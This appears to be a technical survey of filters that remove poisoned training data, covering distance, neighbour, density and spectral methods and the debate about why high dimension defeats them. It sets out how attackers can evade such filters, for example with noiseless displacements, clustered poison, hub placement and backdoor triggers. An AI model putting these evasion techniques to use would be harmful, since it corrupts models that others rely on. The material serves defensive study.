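# Distance-based filtering of poisoned training data in high dimensions

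## Poisoned training data and the filters that measure distance

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The first known case, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025). One defence, distance-based filtering, tries to remove poisoned examples before training by deleting points that lie far from the rest. These filters have a reputation for failing when each example has many features, and researchers disagree about why.

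An attacker can often add examples to a training set without breaking into a system. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out that opening a user account can be enough, because many services keep collecting product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims. They assume that the attacker can add points but cannot change existing ones, which would require compromising the system first. They also assume that the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. NIST counts altering existing examples as poisoning too, and warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public data sets used for training.

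The poisoned fraction, ε, is the number of poisoned points divided by the total number of points in the training set. Steinhardt and colleagues divide by the number of clean points instead, as do Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The two definitions barely differ at 3%, but 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones is 30% by the second definition and 23% by the first.

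Poisoning attacks have different goals. An availability attack raises the model's overall error until the model is useless. For example, early attackers of spam filters sent spam full of words from ordinary mail, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate messages. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs and leaves general performance alone. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) describes one in which slightly altered pictures of frogs, all correctly labelled as frogs, cause a network to classify one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. In a "clean-label" attack like this one, the labels are correct, so a person checking the data would notice nothing. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, appears in the input,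 so the attacker needs some control over the finished model's inputs as well as the training data.

### The filters

The simplest filter starts from the average of each class. Write x for a training point, y for its label and μ_y for the mean of all points with that label. The centroid filter (also called the L2 or sphere defence) removes the point if

$$\|x-\mu_y\|_2 > r_y,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance and r_y is a threshold for that class.

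*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-feature problem with a positive class centred on (1.5, 0) and a negative class centred on (−1.5, 0). Each class has 25 training points and a variance of 0.6 in each feature. Suppose an attacker adds a point at (−1.5, 0), the centre of the negative class, and labels it positive. Its distance from the positive centre is 3, whereas about 95% of genuine positive points lie within 1.9 of that centre and fewer than one in a thousand lies beyond 3. The defender computes the mean from all 26 points labelled positive, so the added point shifts the estimated centre, but only from 1.5 to about 1.38 on the first feature. The added point is still about 2.9 from the new centre, and a filter that removes the single farthest positive point will almost always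 remove it.

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class means. It removes a point if

$$|\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| > s_y,$$

where μ_{−y} is the mean of the other class and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The mislabelled point lies on that line and scores high. A point at (1.5, 3) with a positive label is just as far from its centre, but its slab score is zero. Koh and colleagues explain the rationale: the centroid filter treats every direction alike, whereas the slab filter keeps only the one that separates the classes. A defender gains if the other directions are mostly noise, and loses if the attacker can do damage there.

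Nearest-neighbour filters do not use a centre. One version scores each point by the distance to its k-th closest neighbour and removes the points with the largest scores. Koh and colleagues use k = 5. The score depends on which points can count as neighbours. As written, the formula in Koh and colleagues includes the whole training set, so the mislabelled point at (−1.5, 0) looks ordinary. It is surrounded by negative points, and its fifth neighbour is about half a unit away. Paudice and colleagues instead fit one detector per class. Among positive points only, the same point's fifth neighbour would typically be more than two units away.

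The other version compares labels. For each training point, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, find the k nearest neighbours and the most common label among them. If that label's share of the neighbours reaches a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, the point takes that label:

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\max_c\,\bigl|\{\,j \in N_k(x) : y_j = c\,\}\bigr| \;\ge\; \eta .$$

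Here N_k(x) is the set of neighbours and c runs over the possible labels. This procedure relabels suspicious points and keeps them, whereas Peri and colleagues delete any point whose label is not the most common among its neighbours. Their rule of thumb is to set k to more than twice the number of poisoned points, so that poisoned points cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood.

Raw distances mislead when one part of the data is denser than another. In 2000, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, illustrated the problem with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. The stray may be closer to its nearest neighbour than the loose cluster's points are to theirs, so no single cut-off on distance catches it without also condemning much of the loose cluster. Their local outlier factor compares each point's density with that of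 its neighbours. First comes a smoothed distance from p to a neighbour o,

$$\text{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{\,k\text{-distance}(o),\; d(p,o)\,\},$$

in which k-distance(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. The local density of p, written lrd(p), is one divided by the average of these smoothed distances over p's k neighbours. The score is then

$$\text{LOF}(p)=\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(p)} .$$

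Points deep inside a cluster score close to 1, however loose the cluster is. A point whose neighborhood is much sparser than those of its neighbors scores well above 1.

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, also uses density. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) uses a version in which a point is a core point if more than MinPts points lie within radius r of it. A border point is not a core point but lies within r of one, and every other point is an outlier. Core points within reach of one another form clusters, and the filter keeps only the largest cluster in each class. It therefore discards both stray points and small clumps separate from the main cluster. An earlier method, *Curie* (2016), also clusters the data first. It then converts each point's average squared distance within its cluster into a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the average)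 and removes points that score too high.

### Thresholds and what they cost

Each of these rules needs a cut-off, most commonly a percentage of the data to remove. Koh and colleagues give the example of discarding the most anomalous 5% of each class. In a class with 1,000 clean points and 30 poisoned ones, this filter discards 51 points, so it loses 21 clean ones even if it removes all 30 poisoned ones. With no attack, it would discard 50 clean points. If poison makes up 10% of the class, at least half of the poison remains, whatever score the filter uses. Among clean points, a filter that removes distant points removes rare but genuine cases first.

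Defenders who have some trusted data can use it to set the filter's cut-off, which is better than guessing what share of points to remove. Paudice and colleagues, in their anomaly-detection paper, score a small trusted set, take a percentile of those scores as the cut-off, and apply it to the untrusted data. They expect to lose about 1% of genuine points at the 99th percentile and about 10% at the 90th. The loss in accuracy was small. On Spambase, a collection of emails, filtering unpoisoned data by distance to the fifth neighbour at the 90th percentile raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 11.7%. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the error rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) likewise assumes a clean initial data set out of the attacker's reach. This assumption matters because an attacker who can poison the reference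 data can move the cut-off. Ding and colleagues instead adjust DBSCAN's radius until the largest cluster has the size that the clean data should have, so they need a figure for the number of poisoned points.

A filter's false positives are the clean points it removes, and its false negatives are the poisoned points it leaves in. Published rates need careful reading because papers divide by different totals. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) reports both rates for several filters on data with 10% poison, and lists 0.09 for each as the result of random guessing. Those baselines make sense only as shares of the whole training set, because flagging a random tenth of the data wrongly removes 9% of all points and misses poisoned points amounting to another 9%. On Spambase, a filter that scores points by their distance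 to their nearest neighbours has a false-negative rate of 0.097. This means that it missed about 97% of the poison, not about 10%.

Comparing a filter with random removal is a useful check for the same reason. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a targeted clean-label attack, poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An outlier filter that discarded 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones, but random removal would have caught 200. The random figure implies that 40% of the images under inspection were poisoned, so an overall poisoning rate of 4% can evidently be much higher within the one class that matters to the attacker.

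### Features, embeddings and two kinds of dimension

A feature is one number recorded about an example, such as how often a given word appears in an email or the brightness of one pixel in a grey-scale image. The number of features is the ambient dimension, d, which is 57 for Spambase and 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Each example is a point in d-dimensional space, and the filters above measure distances in that space.

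A defender can also measure distances between embeddings instead of raw features. An embedding is one of the intermediate vectors that a trained neural network computes from an input. Peri and colleagues use the vector from the network's next-to-last layer. The formulas stay the same, with the embedding φ(x) in place of x. Papers on neural networks often call the space of embeddings "feature space", which can be confused with the space of raw features.

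The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent ways its points vary, which can be smaller than the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates describing each point. Beads on a bent wire have three coordinates each, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any of them. The lower the intrinsic dimension, the more slowly a neighbourhood gains points as its radius grows. Doubling the radius around a bead takes in about twice as many beads, compared with about four times as many on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. Describing each bead with more coordinates doesn't change this growth rate as long as the beads stay on the wire. Ding and colleagues use a formal version of this idea, in which data spread evenly over a flat surface inside a much larger space have a dimension that depends only on the surface.

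### A disputed curse

Many papers say that distance-based filters suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", but they mean different things by it. Müller and colleagues attribute the problem to distance itself, writing that neighbour voting, distance to the nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor all suffer because they rest on "a notion of metric distance". The usual argument for such a claim is that distances become nearly equal as the number of features grows. Their own results fit this argument poorly, because each filter missed the largest share of poison on a data set with 30 or 57 features, not on the images with 784.

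In the anomaly-detection paper, Paudice and colleagues consider a statistical problem, the difficulty of estimating how data are distributed when there are many features and few examples. They nonetheless found that distances were reliable indicators of poisoning. On the digit images, with 784 features and only 800 clean training points, poison equal to 20% of the clean data raised the error to 39.1%, and filtering by distance to the fifth neighbour reduced it to 7.9%. The attack in that test was not designed to evade a filter, so the result gives defenders only limited reassurance.

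Steinhardt and colleagues found a collection of film reviews much easier to poison than two image sets. They attributed this to its "high dimensionality and abundance of irrelevant features", which give an attacker room to place harmful points that no filter removes. Ding and colleagues agree that this room exists but say that intrinsic dimension creates it. Another explanation is that distance is the wrong quantity to test, since poisoned points may share a direction without any of them being unusually far out. Spectral filters look for that direction.

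Koh and colleagues describe an attack that places poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours and passes a nearest-neighbour test. The attack would work just as well with two features as with two thousand.

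## The view that distances lose contrast as features are added

The best-known explanation of why distance-based filters fail is distance concentration, the tendency of all points to become almost equally far from one another as features are added, so that a poisoned point cannot stand out. A theorem formalizes this tendency.

### The theorem

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the theorem in 1999 for database searches, in which a user supplies a query point and wants the data point nearest to it. They assume n data points from one distribution and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let D_min and D_max be the distances to the nearest and farthest of the n points. Suppose that for some fixed power p > 0,

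$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{(E[D^p])^2}\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } d\to\infty .$$

Then for every ε > 0, however small (here ε is only a margin, not the poisoned fraction),

$$P\bigl[D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\bigr]\;\to\;1 .$$

The proof starts by dividing D^p by its mean. The scaled distance has mean 1, and under the condition its variance goes to 0 as d grows, so it converges to 1 in probability. Because n stays fixed, all n scaled distances converge to 1 together, and so does the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

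The condition holds easily because a squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the features are independent and identically distributed, the mean of the sum grows in proportion to the number of features, d. Its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, because large and small terms partly cancel. The standard deviation divided by the mean therefore shrinks as 1/√d, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 features than with 100.

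Features need not be independent for distances to concentrate. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every feature is correlated with every other. In another example, the i-th feature has variance 1/i, so later features hardly matter, yet the theorem's condition for concentration still holds. The theorem gives no rate, and concentration is very slow in this second example, where 10,000 features concentrate distances only about as much as 58 independent features of equal variance.

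To see how quickly contrast disappears, Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed features. The farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. Contrast was higher in a real collection of about 13,500 images described by 64 colour features, where only 15% of queries had half the images within three times the distance to the nearest one.

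### A displaced point

A filter can still work when the ratio is close to 1, because it can subtract the typical distance and examine what remains. Its success depends on how large a poisoned point's extra distance is compared with the ordinary variation in clean points' distances.

Suppose that clean points have d features, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One poisoned point has the same noise, but the attacker has shifted it by 5 in a single direction. The defender knows the true centre and uses a centroid filter. For clean points, the squared distance to the centre has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The shift adds 25 to the poisoned point's mean squared distance, whatever d is. The table compares this increase with the standard deviation and shows how often the filter removes the poisoned point if its threshold also removes 5% of clean points.

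| Features (d) | Typical distance of a clean point (√d) | The added 25, in standard deviations | Chance of removing the poisoned point | Displacement worth 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 12.5 | over 99% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 | about 50% | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.18 | about 7% | 20.6 |

With 10,000 features, the filter is hardly more likely to remove the poisoned point than a clean one, because the full distance adds the point's deviation along one direction to the noise of 9,999 others. The point is still 5 standard deviations out along that direction. A filter that measured only that direction, and again removed 5% of clean points, would miss it about once in a thousand times.

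The last column follows from setting the squared displacement Δ² equal to c standard deviations:

$$\Delta^2=c\sqrt{2d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta=\sqrt{c}\,(2d)^{1/4}.$$

The displacement needed for detection therefore grows as d to the power 1/4, so a hundred times as many features require a displacement only 3.2 times as large. The typical distance grows faster, as √d. If the displacement also grows as √d, as it does when the attacker shifts every feature by half a unit, extra features make detection easier. That shift amounts to 1.8 standard deviations at d = 100 and almost 18 at d = 10,000. So the loss of contrast hurts the defender only when the displacement stays small while irrelevant features are added.

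The same example shows why a vanishing ratio can mislead. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, point out that in Gaussian data the mean distance to the centre grows like √d while the standard deviation of that distance stays nearly constant, at about 0.7. At d = 10,000, clean points lie 100 ± 0.7 from the centre, so a poisoned point at 105 would be conspicuous even though it is only 5% farther out. The displaced point goes undetected because its noise is almost perpendicular to its displacement, so by Pythagoras its distance from the centre increases only from 100 to about 100.12.

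### Neighbours, densities and clusters

Filters that compare points with their neighbours lose the signal in much the same way. With the centre at zero, the squared distance between points x and y is

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\langle x,y\rangle .$$

The first term is the same for every neighbour y, so a point far from the centre is far from every other point. In Gaussian data with many features, ranking points by distance to their fifth neighbour therefore gives largely the same order as ranking them by distance to the centre. A nearest-neighbour filter then behaves much like a centroid filter and has the same difficulty with the displaced point.

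The local outlier factor compares densities, which it computes from distances to neighbours. At d = 2, the displaced point is typically 2.7 times as far from clean points as they are from one another. It is only 6% farther at d = 100 and 0.06% farther at d = 10,000. The densities therefore become nearly equal, and every score approaches 1. A fixed cut-off such as 1.5 then flags no points, and a filter that removes the highest-scoring few per cent of points removes mostly clean ones.

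DBSCAN counts each point's neighbours within a chosen radius. At d = 10,000, about 95% of the distances between clean points lie between 139.5 and 143.4. A radius well below this band leaves almost every point isolated, and one well above it joins all the points together. No radius in between isolates the displaced point, because its typical distance to the others is 141.5. DBSCAN can still separate clusters that lie far apart, because the distance between their centres can exceed the width of the band.

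### Hubs

As features are added, some points become neighbours far more often than others, even though distance concentration might suggest that all points become equally good neighbours. For each point, Radovanović and colleagues count how many other points have it among their k nearest. The average count is always k, but with many features a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many points, while others, called antihubs, are among those of few or none.

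With 10,000 Gaussian points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts (a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetric distribution) was 0.12 with three features, 2.1 with 20 and 19.2 with 100. With 100 features, some points were on several hundred lists. The hubs were the points closest to the centre. A point's count had almost no relation to its distance from the centre with three features, but the rank correlation was −0.87 with 100. This follows from the formula above, because a point with an unusually small ‖x‖² is a little closer to the other points. When distances are otherwise nearly equal, that small difference is enough to put it on many lists.

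An attacker can exploit hubs against filters that compare a point's label with its neighbours' labels. At d = 10,000, a point at the centre is about 100 from every clean point, while clean points are about 141 from each other, so the central point is the nearest neighbour of every clean point. If an attacker places three mislabelled points there, a filter with k = 5 finds a wrong majority around every clean point. Setting k above twice the number of poisoned points, as Peri and colleagues recommend, prevents this, but the defender has to know roughly how many poisoned points there are.

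Antihubs cause false positives. Radovanović and colleagues argue that the real problem with high dimension is that it creates artificial outliers, whereas the usual view is that concentration makes every point look like an equally good outlier. In uniformly distributed data, which contain no real outliers, they found that the gap between the largest and smallest of the points' distances to their fifth-nearest neighbours widened as they added features. A filter whose cut-off suits data with few features will therefore discard clean points when there are many features.

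Hubs also occur in real data, though they are less pronounced than the number of features would suggest. Across 50 data sets, the skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled the values within each feature, which destroys the relations between features but leaves their number unchanged. This raised the skewness considerably in most of the data sets with many features, an increase that the number of features cannot explain.

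### Changing the norm

If Euclidean distance loses contrast, another distance might keep it. The L_p distance between x and y is

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-y_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

which is Euclidean distance for p = 2 and the sum of the absolute differences, or Manhattan distance, for p = 1. For p below 1 it is a "fractional" distance, which violates the triangle inequality. As p grows without limit, only the largest single difference counts.

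In 2001, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, made the case for small p. For two uniformly distributed points, they showed that the expected relative contrast, (D_max − D_min)/D_min, is approximately

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{(2p+1)\,d}}$$

when d is large, with a constant C that does not depend on p. Smaller values of p give more contrast, but the contrast falls as 1/√d for all of them. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance helps as much as dividing the number of features by 5/3, and even p close to zero helps only as much as dividing it by five.

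Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. On artificial clusters with 20 features, k-means clustering assigned about 99% of points correctly with p = 0.3 and 89% with Euclidean distance. On Musk, a data set describing molecules, they counted the nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class as the point in question, and found 893 with p = 0.5, 405 with Euclidean distance and 140 with random matching.

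The advantage did not hold up in a broader test. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, compared eight values of p on 37 classification problems with between 4 and 5,000 features, classifying each point by its 11 nearest neighbours. Smaller p gave more contrast but not better classification, and the smallest value, 0.01, was among the worst. When they compared all eight values together, they found no significant difference between p = 0.5, 1 and 2, although Euclidean distance was slightly worse than Manhattan distance in most direct comparisons.

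Later theory supports these results. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) proves that a point's L_p distance from the origin concentrates exponentially fast in d when features are independent and identically distributed, without heavy tails or too much probability close to zero. The rate has a lower bound independent of p, so tuning p cannot fix a filter on such data. The exception is a feature that is exactly zero with positive probability, as word counts often are. For very small p, the distance from the origin then depends mainly on how many entries are non-zero, and that number varies from point to point. In the paper's simulations, replacing the zeros with 0.001 restored concentration. Even with the zeros left in, a filter using very small p would largely flag emails for containing many different words, which is weak evidence of poisoning.

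Contrast is a poor guide to choosing a norm for detecting poison. Suppose the displacement of 5 lies entirely in one feature. At d = 100, it raises squared Euclidean distance by 1.8 standard deviations but Manhattan distance by only 0.7, even though Manhattan distance has better contrast. With Gaussian features, unlike uniform ones, the largest single coordinate has far more contrast than either distance at d = 10,000. A filter that uses it and discards 5% of clean points would catch the poisoned point about two-thirds of the time, compared with 7% of the time for Euclidean distance. But if the attacker spread the displacement evenly over all features, the largest coordinate would be almost useless for detecting the point, despite its high contrast. The best norm depends on how the attacker distributes the displacement, which the defender does not know in advance.

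### Data that keep their contrast

The theorem's condition fails for some data, however many features they have. In the simplest case Beyer and colleagues give, all the features are identical, so the points lie on a diagonal line. They also simulated points on a plane described by up to 100 features, and the contrast stayed at the level of two-dimensional data. Clustered data also keep their contrast if the query falls inside a cluster. That cluster is then clearly closer than the rest, although the points within it may be hard to tell apart by distance.

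In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of the theorem. If the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1, the relative variance in the condition must tend to 0, provided the sample is large enough for the expected value to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. Data whose relative variance stays above zero therefore keep their contrast.

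Their main example is data with shared hidden causes. Suppose that each feature is a multiple of one hidden factor y plus independent noise, x_i = a_i y + δ_i. For squared Euclidean distance from the origin, the relative variance tends to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\Bigl(E[y^2]+\dfrac{\sum_i E[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\Bigr)^{2}}$$

when this limit exists. If y and the noise are standard Gaussian and every a_i is 1, the limit is 0.5, and distances remain widely spread. If only one feature in ten responds to y, the limit drops to 0.017, about the value for 121 independent Gaussian features, and it stays there however many more features arrive in the same proportion. Distances concentrate fully only if the share of features that respond to y shrinks towards zero. Irrelevant features are thus the main culprit in this model.

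Durrant and Kabán also compared real data sets with thousands of features. In a set of 25 cancer samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, the squared distance from any sample to half of the others was at most 1.67 times the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. Distances were much more spread out in a collection of 1,740 research papers, even though it had more features (13,649 words).

Filtering can get worse even when contrast increases. If one shared Gaussian factor is added to every feature in the displaced-point example, distances no longer concentrate, but the centroid filter does worse. The factor makes clean points' squared distances to the centre vary so much that, at d = 100, the 25 added by the displacement is only 0.17 standard deviations, instead of 1.8. A nearest-neighbour filter does better because it mostly compares a point with others that have a similar value of the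 factor. Concentration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a distance-based filter to fail.

### Random points and chosen points

The theorem assumes that all the data are drawn at random from one distribution and that the query is independent of them. An attacker can break both assumptions. Beyer and colleagues note that a query identical to a data point has a meaningful nearest neighbour in any number of dimensions, since the distance is zero. Poisoned points placed close together likewise stay close. At the other extreme, if a careless attacker puts a point 1,000 units from the centre, the simplest filter will remove it, even with 10,000 features.

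A careful attacker can hide a much larger displacement by leaving out the random noise. The displaced point carried the same noise as the clean data, and this noise used up nearly all of the distance that the filter allows. If the attacker instead moves a noiseless point by 100 in one direction at d = 10,000, its distances to the centre and to the clean points are exactly typical. Yet it lies 100 standard deviations out along that direction, 20 times as far as the displaced point. The displacement an attacker can hide this way grows as √d, faster than the d^{1/4} of the random example.

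## The view that distance is the wrong quantity to test

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is bad, offers a second explanation of why distance-based filters fail. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, argue that when there are many features, a defender cannot identify bad points individually, even if together they move the mean a long way. On this view, a better measure of distance would not help much, and the filter has to look for a direction that many points share.

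Robust statisticians mostly study how to estimate a mean. This matters for machine learning because the standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts a model at each step by an average over training examples. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a robust mean estimate can therefore be used in many robust learning algorithms. They assume a strong attacker who inspects the clean data and then replaces any fraction ε of it with arbitrary points.

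### Poison at an ordinary distance

Suppose again that clean points have d independent Gaussian features with variance 1. They lie about √d from their mean, so a distance-based filter needs a cut-off above √d.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, a paper they first released in 2016, begin with a rule of this kind, which they call naive pruning. It removes a point x_i if

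$$\bigl|\{\,j:\|x_i-x_j\|_2>R\,\}\bigr|>2\varepsilon N,\qquad R=C\sqrt{d\log(N/\tau)},$$

where N is the number of points, τ is the chance of failure that the defender accepts, and C is a constant. In words, a point goes if too many others are far from it. Because the rule compares pairs of points, it doesn't need a trustworthy centre.

With probability at least 1 − τ, naive pruning removes no clean points, because clean points all lie within R of one another and there are too few poisoned points to cause any of them to be removed. Every surviving point also lies within a constant multiple of √(d log(N/τ)) of the true mean, because it must have at least one clean point within R. This limits the error that any single poisoned point can cause, but does little to limit the error that many can cause together. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the mean of the surviving points can still be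 off by order ε√d.

To see where this figure comes from, let μ be the true mean and v any direction, written as a vector of length 1. If the attacker places a fraction ε of the data at μ + √d·v, the mean becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon(\mu+\sqrt d\,v)=\mu+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,v .$$

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.03, the mean moves by 3, although every poisoned point is at an ordinary distance of 100. With two features, the same attack would move it by only 0.04. Under this explanation, too, more features make the attack more damaging, but the reason is that an attacker can hide poison farther from the mean, rather than that distances lose contrast.

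The poison is conspicuous along v. The variance in that direction is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d\;=\;0.97+291\;\approx\;292,$$

where the first term is the spread of the clean points and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. Without the attack it would be 1.

Replacing the mean with a median does not solve the problem. Suppose the attacker places the poison one unit above the true mean in every feature, which again puts it at a distance of 100. Each feature's median then moves by only 0.039, but over 10,000 features these errors combine into a distance of 3.9, which is worse than the mean's 3. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also be wrong by order ε√d, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. The Tukey median avoids this growth in error by considering every direction, but computing it is intractable in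 general. Before 2016, nobody knew an efficient method whose error did not grow with a power of d.

### The spectral filter

The way out, as Diakonikolas and Kane describe it, is to give up on finding all the poison. If an attacker scatters points at distance √d in random directions, telling them from clean points may be impossible, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Moving the mean far takes a "conspiracy" of points that err in roughly the same direction, and this inflates the variance there. The spectral filter looks for the inflated variance:

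1. Remove the extreme points by naive pruning.
2. Compute the mean μ̂ of the remaining n points and their covariance matrix,
$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i}(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^{\top}.$$
For any direction v of length 1, vᵀΣ̂v is the variance of the data along v.
3. Find the direction in which this variance is largest, called the top eigenvector. The variance along it is the top eigenvalue.
4. If the top eigenvalue is about as small as it would be for clean data, stop and keep the remaining points.
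5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from μ̂ along the top eigenvector, and remove the points beyond a cut-off.
6. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the top eigenvector is the attacker's direction and the top eigenvalue is about 292. Clean points lie at −3, give or take 1, along this direction when measured from the shifted mean, and the poison lies at 97. Any cut-off between 10 and 90 removes all the poison and almost no clean points. Removing poison placed in several directions would take several rounds of filtering.

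The cut-off is harder to choose when the groups overlap. For Gaussian data, at most a fraction 2exp(−T²/2) of clean points lie more than T from their mean in any fixed direction. The filter uses a T beyond which there are several times as many points as this bound allows, so that most of the points it removes are poisoned. Diakonikolas and Kane require that at least two-thirds of the removed points be poisoned. Some clean points will inevitably be removed too, and they report that an earlier method designed to remove only outliers had errors that grew with the logarithm of d.

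The top eigenvector is also the first principal component, so the same calculation appears in methods that reduce the dimension before measuring distances. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, two defences against backdoor attacks on image classifiers, apply spectral filtering to embeddings.

### Why the guarantee does not depend on d

Suppose the filter has stopped, and the poison that remains is displaced by Δ on average in some direction. The displacement shifts the mean by εΔ and adds about εΔ² to the variance in that direction. (The exact figure is ε(1 − ε)Δ², but the factor 1 − ε hardly matters for small ε.) If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, then εΔ² is at most about λ, and so

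$$(\varepsilon\Delta)^2=\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon\Delta^2\le\varepsilon\lambda
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\varepsilon\Delta\le\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}.$$

The argument does not depend on the number of features. The mean shift grows in proportion to Δ while the added variance grows in proportion to Δ², so poison far enough out to do serious harm can be detected by the variance it adds.

An attacker can try to avoid this by spreading the poison over k perpendicular directions, still at a distance of 100. With ε = 0.03, the extra variance in each direction is 300/k, and the mean moves by 3/√k. With 100 directions, the extra variance is 3 and the shift is 0.3. With 3,000 directions, the extra variance is only 0.1, which may well pass the filter, but the shift is only 0.055. In each case the shift equals √(ελ), the largest the bound allows, but is still small.

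The full theorem puts the error at order δ + √(ελ). The extra term δ covers an attacker who deletes clean points as well as adding bad ones. In Gaussian data, the most extreme fraction ε of points in a given direction lie roughly √log(1/ε) out, so deleting them moves the mean by order ε√log(1/ε) and changes the variance by order ε log(1/ε). A filter cannot usefully set λ below this change in variance. Substituting it for λ gives

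$$\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

which is therefore the order of the whole error. For ε = 0.03 this is 0.056, times a constant, whether there are 100 features or 10,000. Naive pruning allows a shift of at least 3 with 10,000 features. No method could do much better than the spectral filter, however long it ran. An attacker can make data from two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε look exactly alike, so some error of order ε is inevitable.

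All of this concerns the mean. Poison that barely moves the mean may stay in the training set. That is fine for estimating an average, but less reassuring against a targeted or backdoor attack, where a few points can do damage without moving any average very far.

### Pruning and filtering compared

Theoretical work had produced efficient methods that tolerate a constant fraction of bad data, but the first versions needed impractically many points. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the number of points needed and tested the spectral filter against simpler methods. Their data sets had 100 to 400 features and 1,000 points per feature, up to 400,000 points in total, with a poisoned fraction of 0.1. The clean points were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

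They designed the poison to be hard to prune. The true mean was 1 in every feature. For half the poisoned points, each feature was 0 or 1 at random. The other half were zero in all but the first two features, which took a few larger values. At d = 400, the first half lie only about 14 from the true mean, compared with 20 for clean points, so a filter that removes distant points would not remove them. About a quarter of the poison stands out, at a distance of nearly 23. Removing exactly those points would reduce the shift in the mean from 1.5 to about 1.0.

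Without any defence, this poison moves the mean by 0.79 at d = 100 and by 1.52 at d = 400. Averaging only the clean points would give an error of about 0.03 in both cases, because the number of points grew with the number of features. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the errors of the plain mean, pruning, the geometric median and a method based on random subsets all grew with d. The spectral filter's error stayed almost the same as that of the clean points' mean. Other kinds of poison gave the same pattern.

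This is good evidence for the theory's explanation of why pruning fails, since the filter succeeded on the same data. But the conditions were favourable, with plentiful points and clean data that matched the filter's assumptions exactly. The filter also needed tuning, because a straightforward implementation removed no outliers in many realistic tests. The researchers adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the poisoned fraction. A defender would need a rough estimate of that fraction to do the same.

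They also tried real data, the genetic records of about 1,400 Europeans reduced to 20 features. Plotting these records along their two main directions of variation produces something close to a map of Europe. Adding noise points ruined the map, and pruning did not restore it, but the spectral filter largely did. The filter also removed some genuine records, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers in a mostly Western European sample. A spectral filter can thus remove rare but genuine records as readily as distance-based filters do.

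### What the filter needs to know

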